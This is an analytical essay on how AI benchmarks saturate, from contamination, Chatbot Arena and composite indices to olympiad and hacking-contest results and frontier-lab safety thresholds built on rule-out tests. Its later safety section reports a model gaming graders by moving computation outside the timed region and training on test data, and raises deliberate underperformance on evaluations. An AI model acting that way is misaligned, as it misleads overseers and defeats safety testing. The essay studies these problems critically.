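When a benchmark's questions are secret, outsiders have to trust whoever holds them. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified because everything in it was public, and critics could audit Humanity's Last Exam for the same reason. FrontierMath's problems were private, but OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI made this widely known only around the time OpenAI announced o3's score. There is no evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, but rivals without such access had good reason to be cautious about comparing their scores with o3's.

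Another fix is to keep changing the questions. LiveBench, which Colin White and colleagues launched in 2024, draws on recent mathematics competitions, news articles and research papers, so that a model trained earlier cannot have seen them. Changing the questions helps against contamination but, like keeping them secret, does not prevent saturation. LiveBench was highly saturated according to Akhtar and colleagues' index. As in CASP, new questions also change the difficulty, so someone has to rerun old models to keep scores comparable over time.

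Dynabench, a 2021 platform from Facebook's AI researchers and others, collected questions in rounds. People wrote questions while a model answered them live, and kept the ones it got wrong. The next round used a model trained on those questions. In effect, Dynabench repeated the filter used for Humanity's Last Exam in each round, which makes scores from different rounds hard to compare.

Test makers can also keep the questions easy and score them more strictly. For *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google wrote 544 prompts that people find simple, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts come in families of four. The top five models got 96% to 98% on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across a family.

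Much of that drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four in a row right 89% of the time. The stricter rule spreads out the top scores but adds little to the single-try scores as evidence of which model is better. It is still useful to users, because most real jobs involve many steps. The benchmark also revealed a definite weakness in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers and where extra thinking time helped much less than it did on text.

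### Votes and composite scores

Chatbot Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started in 2023, has no questions of its own. A user types anything, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings, so that a model rated $R_A$ beats one rated $R_B$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

This is the Rasch curve with an opponent's strength in place of a question's difficulty. The scale has no top, because a better model can always win more often. But it works only while voters can tell which answer is better, and people who cannot check a proof may vote for the one that reads well.

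In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues criticised how the site was run. Some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta had tried 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good, the highest rating among them will be about two standard errors too high by luck. Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received around a fifth of the voting data, which they could use for training, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared less than a third. The Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis. But the version of Llama 4 that had come second on the leaderboard was an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the one Meta released ranked far lower.

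A composite index combines several tests, and its publisher replaces each one as models saturate it. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond from its Intelligence Index on 4 September, calling it an exceptional test that models had now saturated. It had put off changes to keep the index stable during a run of major launches, then decided it could not wait. Version 5 followed less than eight weeks later, adding two tests, upgrading three and removing three. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine tests and the weight of each.

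The number is easy to misread because a new version of the test can lower scores without any model getting worse. On 2 September the company reported a score of 59 on the old version for Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's lighter models. On 27 October the best model in the world on the new version, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58.

The change also widened the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model, which governments and companies follow closely, from 3 points under the old version to 12 under version 5. This is more likely because the older tests were too easy to show the whole gap than because open-weight developers had tuned their models to public tests and did worse on private ones. Two public tests produce about 7 of the 12 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model (its maker had not yet released the weights), trails Claude Opus 5.5 by 31 points on HLE-Diamond, which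 counts for 10% of the overall score, and by 25 on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific tasks that counts for 15%.

The replacements tend to be small, because each task takes experts a long time to write and models a long time to do. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 on it by 63% to 59%, or about three tasks, but each score has a standard error of nearly six points. The replacements are also expensive to run, whereas a university group could have run GLUE on its own machines. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* lists a cost of $26.54 and a time of 44 minutes per task.

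Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5 to track models over time on one continuous scale, much like Epoch AI's Capabilities Index.

### Developers choose their own tests

When every group reported scores on the same benchmark, nobody had to decide what to compare. Akhtar and colleagues found 190 different benchmarks in 61 developer reports. With that much choice, a developer can report only accurate figures and still make its own model look good by selecting the benchmarks on which it does well.

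Anthropic's launch table for Claude Fable 5.2 and its sister model Mythos 5.2 has 15 lines of scores. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) counts 13 on which one of the two comes first. Several lines have no score for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The companies had used different tasks on a cybersecurity test, and Fable ran at a higher effort setting than Carbon on FrontierCode 2.0, a private programming test. Two of the lines score the same test of office work in different ways and have different winners. Fable met more of the written requirements, but Claude Opus 5.5 had the higher rating in head-to-head comparisons, by 1,800 to 1,785, which by the usual formula means Opus would win 52% of the time.

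Independent testers can still check some published scores. Anthropic's table gives GPT-6 Astra 42.8% on FrontierCode 2.0, close to the 42% that Artificial Analysis had measured. But testers need access to the real model, and they don't always get it. Claude Fable may pass a request to a weaker model when the request triggers its safeguards. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 for this reason. On one programming benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%.

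The speech contest of 1987 worked because DARPA chose the test and paid people to enter. No one is in that position now. OpenAI came closest when it told the industry which programming benchmark to drop and which to adopt, but it was also a competitor, and it had to withdraw half of the advice within months. Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models, describes the difficulty in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (2026): "Hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard." Hill-climbing means raising a score step by step.

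The turnover of benchmarks has also hurt forecasters, who like benchmarks because they can use scores to check predictions. Benjamin Todd, a writer who was more optimistic about AI progress than most, predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September, he reported in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

Epoch AI had corrected or removed 42% of the problems in the meantime, which must have raised the scores somewhat but cannot explain why Todd's forecast was so far off. Even if all those problems had been impossible to get right, a model that solved 94% of the rest would have scored about 55% on the original set. There is now little point in making another forecast about the same test. A forecast for 2028 would need a benchmark that is still difficult then and that somebody is still willing to run.

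## Contests built for people: olympiads, programming finals and hacking games

AI developers who need hard new questions can also take them from contests for people. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) has set new problems for school pupils since 1959, and the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) sets them for university students. Models cannot have trained on problems that only the organising committee has seen. Experienced judges mark the answers under settled rules. The contests also already produce scores from hundreds of strong human contestants, whereas ImageNet's best-known human score came from one annotator.

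The drawback is that the organisers choose problems to separate talented young people from each other, and they set very few because contestants have only a few hours.

### From silver to full marks

IMO contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours each to solve six problems. Each problem is worth seven points, and contestants must prove their answers. In the ICPC final, teams of three students share one computer and have five hours to write programs for about a dozen problems. A program earns credit only if it passes all the judges' tests.

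| Contest | System | Score | Time | Who marked the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2024 | Google | 28 of 42 | up to three days | two mathematicians, by IMO rules |
| IMO 2025 | Google | 35 of 42 | as for contestants | IMO organisers |
| IMO 2025 | OpenAI | 35 of 42 | as for contestants | three former IMO medallists |
| ICPC 2025 | Google | 10 of 12 | five hours | ICPC judges |
| ICPC 2025 | OpenAI | 12 of 12 | five hours | ICPC judges |
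| IMO 2026 | Xiaohongshu | 42 of 42 | a fixed limit | IMO organisers |

In 2024, people had to translate the problems into Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs, before Google's system could attempt them. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026) reports that the system solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others. A year later, Google and OpenAI used language models that read the problems in ordinary English, and both solved the same five problems.

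OpenAI's and Google's models worked under different conditions in 2025. OpenAI's had no tools or internet access, while Google's received some general hints and a collection of past solutions, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025). AFP's *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025) reported that the IMO confirmed Google's score. OpenAI relied on former medallists instead, as Jiang, Nash and colleagues (2025) noted in *openai claiming gold medal results*, on a forum for Lean users. The organisers could not confirm how much computing power the models had used or whether people had helped them, according to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*.

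Five teenagers scored full marks that year, beating both models. In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, said their own systems had scored full marks. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that 7 of the 666 human contestants also scored full marks. Companies received the problems only after the contestants had finished, and Xiaohongshu says it allowed no human intervention.

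AI had already overtaken the best students in programming. OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the 2025 ICPC final in Baku. An official judge assessed the programs it submitted alongside the human entries, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). The winning team, from St. Petersburg State University, solved 11 problems, and the next two teams solved 10 each, according to CPHOF (2025), a record of programming contests.

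Google's Gemini also solved 10 problems, including one about filling reservoirs through a network of ducts that none of the 139 human teams solved. The contest breaks ties by adding up the time a team took to reach each solution. Gemini's total was 677 minutes, compared with 1,116 for the University of Tokyo, the faster of the two human teams that solved 10. Lin and Cheng (2025) also say in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that the organisers checked the solutions but did not validate the system that produced them.

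### What full marks leave out

A perfect score on six problems is weaker evidence of a model's ability than it seems. If a model solves each problem with probability $p$, independently of the others, it solves all six with probability $p^6$. For $p=0.61$ that is about 5%. If ten such models took the exam, there would be a 41% chance that at least one got everything right. Companies don't have to announce failed attempts, so the public may hear only about the perfect score.

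Luck is not a good explanation for the 2026 results, though. The investor Deedy Das gave the exam to four other leading AI models and reported 42 points for each. Anthropic had Claude Opus 5 write four separate solutions to every problem. A panel of three AI models accepted all 24, and human experts gave full marks to the six solutions they checked, one per problem.

So many systems now have top scores that the olympiad exam can no longer show which is better. Xiaohongshu's perfect score came from the lightest of the three models in its family, according to Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. Even if the two larger models are better at maths, they could not have scored higher.

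The score also leaves out cost. Cline, which makes programming tools, tested eight models on the 2026 paper, using AI graders. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 30 points, one more than a gold medal required, for 12 cents. Claude Fable 5 got 41 for $17.20, about 140 times as much, and GPT-5.6 Sol got 42 for $3.23. These prices understate what the scores cost, because Cline let each model try several times, kept its best score on each problem, and counted the cost of only one run. Even so, Kimi K3 got only 35 points, compared with 42 in Das's test, so a score probably also depends on the software around the model and on the grader.

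Headlines can also leave out the number of attempts. OpenAI's system solved 11 of the ICPC problems on the first try but needed nine submissions for the hardest, according to a statement by OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad quoted in Willison (2025). The contest adds 20 minutes for each rejected attempt at a problem that a team later solves, so the eight failures would have added 160 minutes. But time only breaks ties between teams that solve the same number of problems, and nobody else solved 12. The system also combined several models, which could run their programs before submitting them.

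Even a score below the maximum can reveal little about ability if the problems leave a gap in difficulty. Evan Chen, a coach of the US olympiad team, rated five of the 2025 problems between 5 and 25 on his difficulty scale and the sixth at 50. Both companies' models solved the five and failed the sixth, so their ability could have been almost anywhere between 25 and 50. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that AI had already solved a problem rated 30 in another contest, and one rated 40 at the 2024 IMO. The real advance was in reliability, because the models had one submission each and wrote five proofs without a logical gap.

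A full score doesn't show the upper limit of a model's ability, so finding that limit takes harder problems. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported that in June 2026, a month before the perfect olympiad scores, the best AI model solved six of ten research-level problems in a test called First Proof.

### Bans and separate divisions in hacking games

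In a capture-the-flag contest, or CTF, players search deliberately vulnerable programs and websites for a hidden string of text, the flag. Most online contests use the "Jeopardy" format, in which each challenge has one flag worth a set number of points. Researchers have built AI tests such as Cybench from these challenges, and AI systems also enter the contests themselves. In one contest with 403 human teams, AI systems were competitive with strong players but not yet ahead of the best, according to CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut* (2026).

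A year later they were good enough to distort the rankings. Debono, who works for OtterSec, a security company that sponsors contests, writes in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* (2026) that GPT-5.5 is better than the average player and can solve medium-hard challenges in one go. Debono argues that when AI brings every team close to the maximum score, as on a saturated benchmark, only luck or the amount of AI they can afford still separates them.

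RITSEC, the security club at Rochester Institute of Technology, responded by banning players from giving challenge files to a chatbot, though they could still ask it to explain a concept. In *ritsec 2026*, sylvie (2026), who wrote a third of the challenges, explains how the organisers enforced the rule. Some puzzles would take a competent person 20 to 30 minutes but an AI almost no time, so the organisers asked suspiciously quick teams to describe their solutions. Most offenders gave themselves away by submitting invented flags. A model that cannot solve a challenge often guesses a plausible string, and players submitted these guesses without reading how the model had arrived at them.

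The organisers disqualified over 100 of about 800 teams. Of the top 50 teams in the world ranking on the website CTFtime, 36 took part and 28 of those were disqualified. These figures don't show how common cheating is among players in general, because the organisers mostly checked the top of the scoreboard, where teams using AI were likely to be. Some teams had not read the rules, and in others a few members had lied to their teammates. About twenty teams appealed, and the organisers reversed one decision.

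Staff at AI companies appeared to run two of the banned teams, one from Anthropic and one from the Chinese company Z.ai. They may have found the contest a convenient test, but their entries damaged it for the students. Someone at Anthropic told sylvie that the company was adding safeguards against a repeat.

Brigham Young University's organisers banned the first 21 teams on their scoreboard, and 65 in total, before they had a top ten they trusted, according to *We Had to Ban 65 CTF Teams to Get a Top 10* (2026).

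Other organisers set up separate rankings for people who limited their use of AI. UMassCTF (2026) gave the same challenges to a regular division and an "Old Fashioned" one, where players could consult chatbots but not hand a whole challenge to an autonomous agent. The Old Fashioned division relied on honesty and had no prizes, because the organisers feared that a prize would encourage cheating. KalmarCTF had a similar scoreboard for teams that declared they used little AI. This seems a sensible way to keep the contests fun, but results that nobody checks are of little use to employers.

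Technical fixes have not helped much. *Chain of Thought F***s everybody* (Apvrille and Cauquil, 2026), a set of talk slides, reports that Hack10's organisers put a filter in front of the challenge server to block AI traffic, and concludes that all such measures have limits. NorthSec had players report their AI use with each flag, but *CTFs and AI* (cryptax, 2026) points out that players can lie.

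A ban on AI is easier to enforce when all the contestants are in one room. LakeCTF, run by students and staff at the Swiss university EPFL, brought 80 players in ten teams to the campus for an eight-hour final and strictly banned AI.

OtterSec is trying to change the scoring instead, and has put up $100,000 for new formats. In one challenge Debono wrote, teams had to work out how a shooting game communicated with its server, then build bots to beat the other teams' bots. Teams could use AI, but there was no fixed maximum score because their opponents could always improve. Debono admits it is unclear how to adapt this approach to other kinds of challenge, such as cryptography.

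Some contests now test AI directly. CSAW's *Agentic Automated CTF* asks entrants to build an agent that finds flags without human help, and the student contest iCTF added challenges involving AI agents in March 2026, according to ACTION Institute's *Scoreboard from the iCTF 2026* (2026). The idea predates language models. Shapira's *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (2026) describes a 2016 DARPA tournament in Las Vegas in which seven racks of computers attacked each other without human control.

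Programming and data-science sites faced the same choice between banning AI and giving it a place of its own. In September 2024, Codeforces, a large site for programming contests, told players not to give its problems to an AI, though they could still use one for translation and simple code completion. In July 2025, the Japanese site AtCoder let an OpenAI system compete openly in a ten-hour final, where it finished second to the programmer Przemysław Dębiak. Contestants had to find the best solution they could to a task with no maximum score. Kaggle, which had taken over ImageNet's contests, opened a separate arena in August 2025 where AI models play games against each other.

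### Rebuilt games and old ciphers

Some communities without a formal contest lost their shared scoreboard as well. Hobbyists who reconstruct the source code of old video games used the site decomp.dev to track each project's progress. The work had taken volunteer teams years, but it suits AI because a program can check whether the rebuilt game matches the original. In October 2026 the site announced it was closing.

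By that month, people using AI had also cracked most of an online list of unsolved historical ciphers. Historians benefit because they can now read the messages. But nobody can write new historical ciphers to replace the solved ones, the way an olympiad committee can write six new problems every year.

### The comparison with chess

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and people still play chess and follow tournaments. *The Death of the CTF* (2026) draws on how chess adapted to computers and proposes that security contests record players' AI use and set up separate tracks.

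The olympiad exam still separates human contestants, who sit it in a supervised hall, even though it no longer separates the best AI models. The human median in 2026 was 16 points out of 42, and only about one contestant in a hundred got full marks. A university can still learn as much from an applicant's medal as it could in 2020.

It fits open online contests less well. A website can compare the many moves in a chess game with a computer's choices, but a flag is the same string whoever found it. CTF players also have more at stake than most online chess players. Most are students, according to Debono, and they compete for money, travel to finals and a reputation in the field. An online ranking that cannot distinguish their skill from an AI's is a poor guide for an employer, unless the job is directing AI on similar puzzles. Even then, Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) argues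 that professional security testing differs from these games and that AI still needs experienced people to guide it there.

The effect on training is harder to judge. Debono thinks AI breaks the cycle in which beginners fail at a challenge, read someone else's solution and improve. UMassCTF's organisers share the worry about autonomous agents, but they encourage players to use chatbots for questions and debugging. Both are drawing on their experience as organisers, and a comparison of how much beginners learn with and without AI would be better evidence.

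Open online contests seem to be losing their value for ranking people, while supervised ones keep it. But supervised finals are small, and organisers often choose the finalists in an online round, where cheating is hardest to stop. LakeCTF's final had room for 80 players, while about 800 teams entered RITSEC's online contest.

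## Why safety thresholds depend on tests that models fail

AI developers also use puzzles from hacking contests to test before a release whether a model could help someone break into real computer systems. On these tests, a low score is reassuring. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each promised stronger safeguards for models with certain dangerous capabilities, and much of their evidence that a model lacked those capabilities was that it had failed a test.

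### From a feared harm to a test

A developer cannot test for a catastrophe directly, so its safety framework sets thresholds for abilities that would make one much more likely. One threshold in Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. A model that crosses this threshold needs strong security against theft and filters that block dangerous requests.

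That description is still too vague to score models against. Anthropic and outside specialists divided the process of obtaining a weapon into steps and wrote tests for the steps where people tend to get stuck. In two of the tests, a model has to plan how someone would obtain a particular virus, including the laboratory work. A score below 50% counts as evidence that the model lacks this ability, and a score above 80% is a sign that it may have it.

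Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, distinguishes rule-out tests from rule-in tests. If a model fails a rule-out test, Anthropic concludes that it is below a threshold. Passing a rule-in test, which is harder, suggests that the model has crossed the threshold. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests, which the card also applies to two higher thresholds. A model crosses one if it can substantially help a state weapons programme with moderate resources, and the other if it can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic had no formal threshold for hacking.

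The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Its "early warning" tests have alert thresholds that a model should reach some time before it becomes dangerous, so that Google can prepare.

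### Benchmarks in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act also connects test results to safety duties. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which can be judged using benchmarks and other tools. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can designate other models using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include a model's size, its number of users and its benchmark results. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them for those risks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

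The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed what the most advanced models have shown. A saturated benchmark is no use for this comparison, because many ordinary models match the most advanced ones on it. Saturation could therefore make too many models look advanced under the Act, while in a developer's framework it removes an argument that a model is safe.

The computing figure has no ceiling and is easier to check than an ability, but it measures the computation used to train a model, not what the model can do. A developer whose model exceeds the figure may argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and low scores on a relevant benchmark would be natural evidence for that. The law would then be relying on the same inference as the companies. Article 51 requires the Commission to update both the figure and the benchmarks when technology makes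 them outdated.

### The rule-out argument

The argument has three premises.

1. The test is easier than the harmful act, so any model capable of the act would pass.
2. The testers got the model's full effort. They gave it good tools and enough attempts, and used a version that does not refuse dangerous requests.
3. The model failed.

If all three are true, the model cannot carry out the harmful act. Passing the test, however, does not show that the model can carry it out. Similarly, someone who cannot lift 20 kilograms cannot lift 100, but someone who can lift 20 may or may not be able to lift 100.

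In practice the premises are only probably true, and Bayes' rule gives the effect of a result $r$ on the odds that a model is dangerous ($D$) rather than harmless ($H$):

$$\frac{P(D\mid r)}{P(H\mid r)}=\frac{P(D)}{P(H)}\times\frac{P(r\mid D)}{P(r\mid H)}$$

Suppose a developer thinks before testing that there is a 10% chance that its new model has a dangerous ability. Suppose that dangerous models fail the test 5% of the time and harmless ones 90% of the time. The chance that the model is dangerous and fails is 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.005, and the chance that it is harmless and fails is 0.90 × 0.90, or 0.81. If the model fails, the estimate drops to 0.005/(0.005 + 0.81), or about 0.6%. If it passes, the estimate rises to 51%, which is a serious warning, though far from proof.

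Now suppose that models have generally improved, and that dangerous ones pass 99% of the time and harmless ones 95%. A pass leaves the estimated chance that the model is dangerous at 0.099/(0.099 + 0.855), about 10%, so the developer has learned almost nothing. A failure would still lower it to about 2%, but fewer than one model in twenty would fail. The same test has stopped being useful because harmless models became good at it.

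Nobody can measure these percentages directly, since that would require knowing which models are dangerous. The best available evidence is that many people have used models that pass a given test, and no catastrophe has followed. This evidence is weak because those models came with safeguards and perhaps few people have seriously tried to misuse them.

Writing a harder test does not always help, because a rule-out test can be too hard. If 70% of dangerous models would fail the new test, along with 99% of harmless ones, a failure lowers the estimated chance that a model is dangerous only from 10% to about 7%. The test has to be harder than anything harmless models can do but easier than the harmful act, and that range narrows as ordinary models approach the threshold. A failure also misleads if a model recognises the test or deliberately underperforms, because dangerous models would then fail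 more often.

### Claude Opus 4.6

Cybench consists of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from four contests. The hardest took teams of human experts nearly 25 hours, according to AI World. When the benchmark came out in 2024, the best model solved about 17% of the challenges. Anthropic ran 37 of them on Opus 4.6, which succeeded in 93% of single attempts, compared with 79% for Opus 4.5 and 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.6 solved all 37 when given 30 attempts at each.

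Allowing 30 attempts makes sense in a safety test, since an attacker can keep trying, but it makes the test saturate sooner. A model with a 10% chance of solving a challenge on each independent attempt has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 30.

Anthropic declared all its current hacking tests saturated and wrote that it could "no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression". That was true of Cybench but not of every test. On CyberGym, where a model has to reproduce known flaws in open-source software from a description, Opus 4.6 scored 66%, and a later Anthropic model reached 84%. Opus 4.6 also solved only five of seven challenges about taking over insecure server software. Anthropic had no safety threshold for hacking ability, but it added tools for detecting misuse and said it might block malicious traffic.

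Saturation mattered more for the researcher threshold, where a formal decision depended on the results. One task asks a model to speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy calculation for an AI system. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need about eight hours to make it 200 times faster and about 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. The model's best result was 190 times with the company's standard scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work) and 427 times with an experimental one. The same model therefore fell below the eight-hour mark or far above the 40-hour mark, depending on the scaffold. This is direct evidence against the second premise, because a model could improve by as much on any test it appears to fail.

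Opus 4.6 passed most of the other research tasks. On a separate set based on past projects at the company, it scored 0.612, above the limit of 0.6 that Opus 4.5 had already slightly exceeded. It did not reach the threshold on the hardest version of a forecasting problem. It also had to write a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, which is a program that translates code in that language into instructions for a computer. The compiler passed 66% of the complex checks, below the required 90%.

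If a task were necessary for the job, one failure would be enough to show that a model can't do the job. Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 staff, not on these failures. Not relying on the failures seems right, since many good researchers have never written a compiler.

A faulty test can also make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic has a lower checkpoint for models that can do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours. Its test requires a model to solve more than half of the 45 longest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Opus 4.6 solved 21.24 on average, just short of 22.5, although it had passed most of the tests for the higher researcher threshold. OpenAI's audit, described above, found serious faults in at least 16% of the whole benchmark. If the same share of these 45 tasks, about seven, were impossible, Opus 4.6 solved 56% of the rest and should have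 passed.

In biology, the model scored 0.79 and 0.90 on the two virus-planning tasks, where 0.80 indicated a dangerous ability. It correctly answered 48% of a set of virology questions with images, while experts averaged 22%. It was also the first Anthropic model to exceed the lower limit on all six computational biology tasks. In another test, it could not reliably design DNA that would both work and get past the screening used by companies that make DNA to order.

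Anthropic said the automated tests for the state-programme threshold were "largely saturated", so it relied on trials with people and on experts' judgement. It concluded that Opus 4.6 had crossed neither of the higher thresholds. On the researcher threshold, it said it was in "a gray zone where clean rule-out is difficult".

### The same tests on later models

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access only to selected partners because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In June, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. The tests below used Mythos 5, the less restricted version.

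| Test | Score that counts | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, one attempt | none set | 93% | 100% | not run |
| Kernel speed-up, standard scaffold | 300× | 190× | 399× | 431× |
| Speed-up of training a small language model | 4× | 31× | 61× | 70× |
| Compiler, complex checks | 90% | 66% | 77% | 85% |
| Virus-planning task 1 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Virus-planning task 2 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
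| Virology questions with images | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

harshitrathod (2026), in *Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities*, gives the perfect Cybench score for Mythos Preview. By June, Anthropic had stopped running the benchmark and was testing on real software instead.

The loss of such tests confused people outside the company. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, the April version of Mythos Preview was much better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at developing attacks, but many of the benchmarks first used to compare the two models were too close to saturated to show it. Some testers had also used an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5.

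The research tasks stopped being useful as a threshold test in the same months. Mythos Preview exceeded the thresholds on all but one of them, though it sometimes tried to cheat. In one task it moved the calculation outside the part of the program that the grader timed, and in another it found the grader's test data and trained on it. Anthropic excluded those attempts. Mythos 5 passed every research task except the compiler one, and Anthropic reported its results only for comparison with earlier models.

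Some of the remaining failures were hard to interpret. Mythos 5 fell below 0.80 on the first virus-planning task partly because it gave shorter answers and skipped small steps that earned marks. Anthropic did not think the model had lost any dangerous ability. The card also includes results from a simulated attack on an industrial control system, run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. Mythos Preview had succeeded in three of ten attempts, but Mythos 5, the stronger model on most other tests, never succeeded. The institute drew no strong conclusion from this, and it would have been unwise to count the failure as evidence of safety.

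METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI works on its own, tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. METR could not use them to put an upper limit on the model's abilities, though it thought Mythos 5 probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks. Under a revised policy, the threshold in biology was now the ability to replace rare experts in developing new weapons. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below that threshold but "near the border".

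Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reaches the same conclusion on new weapons, again with some uncertainty. It also reports a test in which the model had to run an influence campaign. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and its targets were simulated.

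### How OpenAI and Google responded

OpenAI faced a similar problem the month Anthropic released Opus 4.6. In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High level in cybersecurity. Because it could not rule this out, it treated the model as High and applied the safeguards for that level. Anthropic also could not cleanly rule out that Opus 4.6 had reached the researcher threshold, but had decided that the model was below it.

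In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google said the model had reached the alert threshold for hacking and solved nearly all the hard challenges in Google's older set. Google also tested it on a newer, harder set. The model solved none of those challenges from start to finish, and Google concluded that it had not reached the critical level.

If the first premise is right and a model must be able to solve such challenges before it can do serious harm, its failures on the harder set are strong evidence for that conclusion. But a model might give an attacker a great deal of help without completing any of the challenges alone. Google's approach preserves a measurable result. OpenAI's does not need one, which makes it safer if the tests are poor but more wasteful if the model is harmless.

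### Objections to the companies' reasoning

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, criticised all three companies in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). He wrote that they often reported strong results on biology and hacking tests, then declared the model safe enough without explaining why the results supported this. He also thought they put too little effort into testing their models, which would make the models look safer than they were. The kernel task supports this second criticism, although Anthropic itself found and published the difference.

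The Opus 4.6 card partly addresses his objection by giving a limit for most of its automated biology and research tests, though for none of its hacking tests. It is less clear what result would have changed the decision. Anthropic could cite a test as evidence of safety if the model stayed below the limit, but the test no longer counted if the model exceeded it. Anthropic replies that exceeding the limit on a rule-out test was never meant to show danger. That is correct, but it leaves the company without the evidence it had planned to use, so it has to defend its conclusion on other grounds.

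Anthropic offers such grounds for Mythos 5. Models tend to do worse in real work than on well-defined tests, and getting their best scientific work takes expertise in both the science and AI. Experts who tried to plan attacks with the model also found that it seldom had original ideas and kept working on plans whose flaws it had already noticed. These points are plausible for a lone amateur but less reassuring about a well-funded group, which could hire both kinds of expert. Anthropic thinks the model could significantly help such groups. The company also could not test in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work.

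Another complaint is that a company can change its own thresholds. In one trial, biologists used a model to write a protocol for recreating a virus, and graders looked for 18 possible errors, any of which would make the procedure fail. Anthropic had once said that an average below 4.5 errors would be an important signal, but had lowered that threshold to 1.8 by February 2026. The group using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors, which was above both thresholds. The group using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, according to Anthropic, which would have met the old threshold but not the new one.

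Anthropic said it changed the limit to better reflect how hard it is to carry out a written protocol. This reason has some merit, since a single error can ruin the work, but a determined group could find and correct some errors along the way. Anthropic published the new limit two months before it reported the Mythos Preview result, which makes the change less suspicious than one announced afterwards.

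Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep AI systems under control, objected to a different last-minute change in May 2025. Anthropic had narrowed the security standard for its third level of safeguards just before applying that level for the first time. The standard no longer required protection against theft by employees with access to the systems that process the model. Anthropic called the change minor. Greenblatt was not sure it was, because outsiders did not know how many employees had such access. He also wrote that a company should not quietly lower a requirement just before it has to meet it.

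Anthropic concedes much of the general criticism in the Mythos Preview card, writing that its conclusions increasingly "rely on subjective judgments rather than easy-to-interpret empirical results". It also reports finding mistakes late in testing that could have led it to underestimate the model.

### Treating a saturated test as a crossed threshold

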